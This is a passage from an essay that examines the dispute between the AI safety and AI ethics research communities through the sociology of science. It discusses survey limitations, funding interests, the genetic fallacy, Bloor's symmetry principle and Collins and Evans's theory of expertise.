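The survey has other weaknesses. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and every published average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them answered those questions. Explaining disagreement as a lack of education is also a form of boundary-work, since it treats AI safety researchers as teachers and their critics as pupils. Even so, the survey supports the view that the dispute is about knowledge in one respect, because it found the division among people who were not competing for the same jobs.

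Research papers provide some evidence that the two fields do not disagree deeply about the facts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found very few contested claims in papers that discuss both. But researchers can accept ten risks as real without ranking them, and much of the public argument is about priorities. About a quarter of the positions in these papers also came with conditions, some of which matter in practice. According to one paper, methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups, so a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

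The two communities also share an opponent. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison includes a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who treats regulation as an obstacle to progress and dismisses critics of technology as Luddites or communists. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly regulate the most advanced AI, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. If members of the two camps mainly wanted influence, they would have had good reason to ally against Andreessen, especially once governments turned away from both camps in 2025. Most haven't, which suggests that their disagreement is real. This evidence is not conclusive, because groups that are losing influence sometimes compete harder with each other for what remains.

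### An interest is not an error

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, and their paper defends the concerns behind the institute's 2023 letter. That connection doesn't affect whether Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, which anyone can look up. But readers also rely on the authors to choose which evidence to include. When authors have an interest in the conclusion, readers have good reason to look for what is missing, such as an estimate of how fast AI ethics would have grown without the talk of extinction. Interests matter most when a claim rests on trust alone, as the one-sentence statement on extinction did.

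In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor argued that the same kinds of cause should explain both true and false beliefs, which is known as the principle of symmetry. An analyst who traces concern about extinction to rich donors should therefore also ask who funds concern about bias.

Frank and Klincewicz, who work on the ethics of technology themselves, describe some of the rewards of working on AI ethics. Funding agencies ask for projects on AI, universities advertise posts and doctorates in AI ethics, and ethicists in the field can work with industry, join advisory committees and give prestigious lectures. Frank and Klincewicz report that some academics have relabelled older research as AI ethics, and they cite a description of ethics guidelines as "big business". They also warn that others can exploit ethicists. If one expert argues for a policy and another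 against it, a third party can pick whichever suits its own interests. This is easier because nobody has settled what makes someone an expert in AI ethics.

Researchers have studied the AI safety community more than the AI ethics community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that several scholars have begun to map AI safety but that an equivalent analysis of AI ethics is "largely lacking". The study of AI safety by Ahmed and her colleagues also appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's attack on the field. Good research exists on ethics experts in Brussels and in the insurance industry, but it examined what officials and companies did with ethics, not how ethics researchers decide what to believe. A matching study would examine what students of AI ethics read, which papers FAccT's reviewers reject, who funds the field and what happens to members who disagree with the rest. Until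 somebody does that work, AI safety may seem more insular partly because researchers have studied it more.

### Some expertise is real

An analyst who studies only how people claim expertise may forget to ask whether they have it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made this complaint about their own discipline in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Their colleagues had shown that scientific authority has social causes, but this didn't help governments decide whom to consult. Collins and Evans proposed treating expertise as something real that people acquire by practising a skill among others who have it. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, which is knowing enough to discuss the work competently with those who do it, without being able to do it oneself.

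One of Collins and Evans's main examples comes from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills where the sheep grazed, and government scientists advised the farmers. The scientists knew about radiation but little about hill farming, and they ignored what the farmers told them about how sheep behave and how the land differed from place to place. Collins and Evans argued that the farmers were experts without certificates. The farmers' knowledge came from experience that the general public lacked, so Collins and Evans didn't conclude that everybody's opinion was equally good.

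By this standard, both sides of the AI dispute have real expertise, but only in particular tasks. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure how often a product fails for different groups of people, and METR's staff can test what a model is able to do. A worker who lost a job because of an algorithm may be an expert in the way the Cumbrian farmers were. Nobody has contributory expertise in controlling a machine far more intelligent than people, because nobody has done it. Years of measuring bias or testing models also don't qualify anyone to decide how much a present injustice matters compared with a future disaster, a kind of choice that Collins and Evans left to politics.

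Gieryn found strains and interests acting together in earlier scientists, and they can do so here too. The strain on AI safety researchers is that they are concerned with future systems but can experiment only on present ones, so they can honestly describe their work as far-sighted or as empirical. AI ethics researchers measure harms and judge which of them are unjust, so they can honestly call their work technical or moral. Interests may then affect which description either group gives to a legislator, a donor or a reviewer. Yampolskiy and Gebru could both change their emphasis to suit a rival and still believe everything they said.
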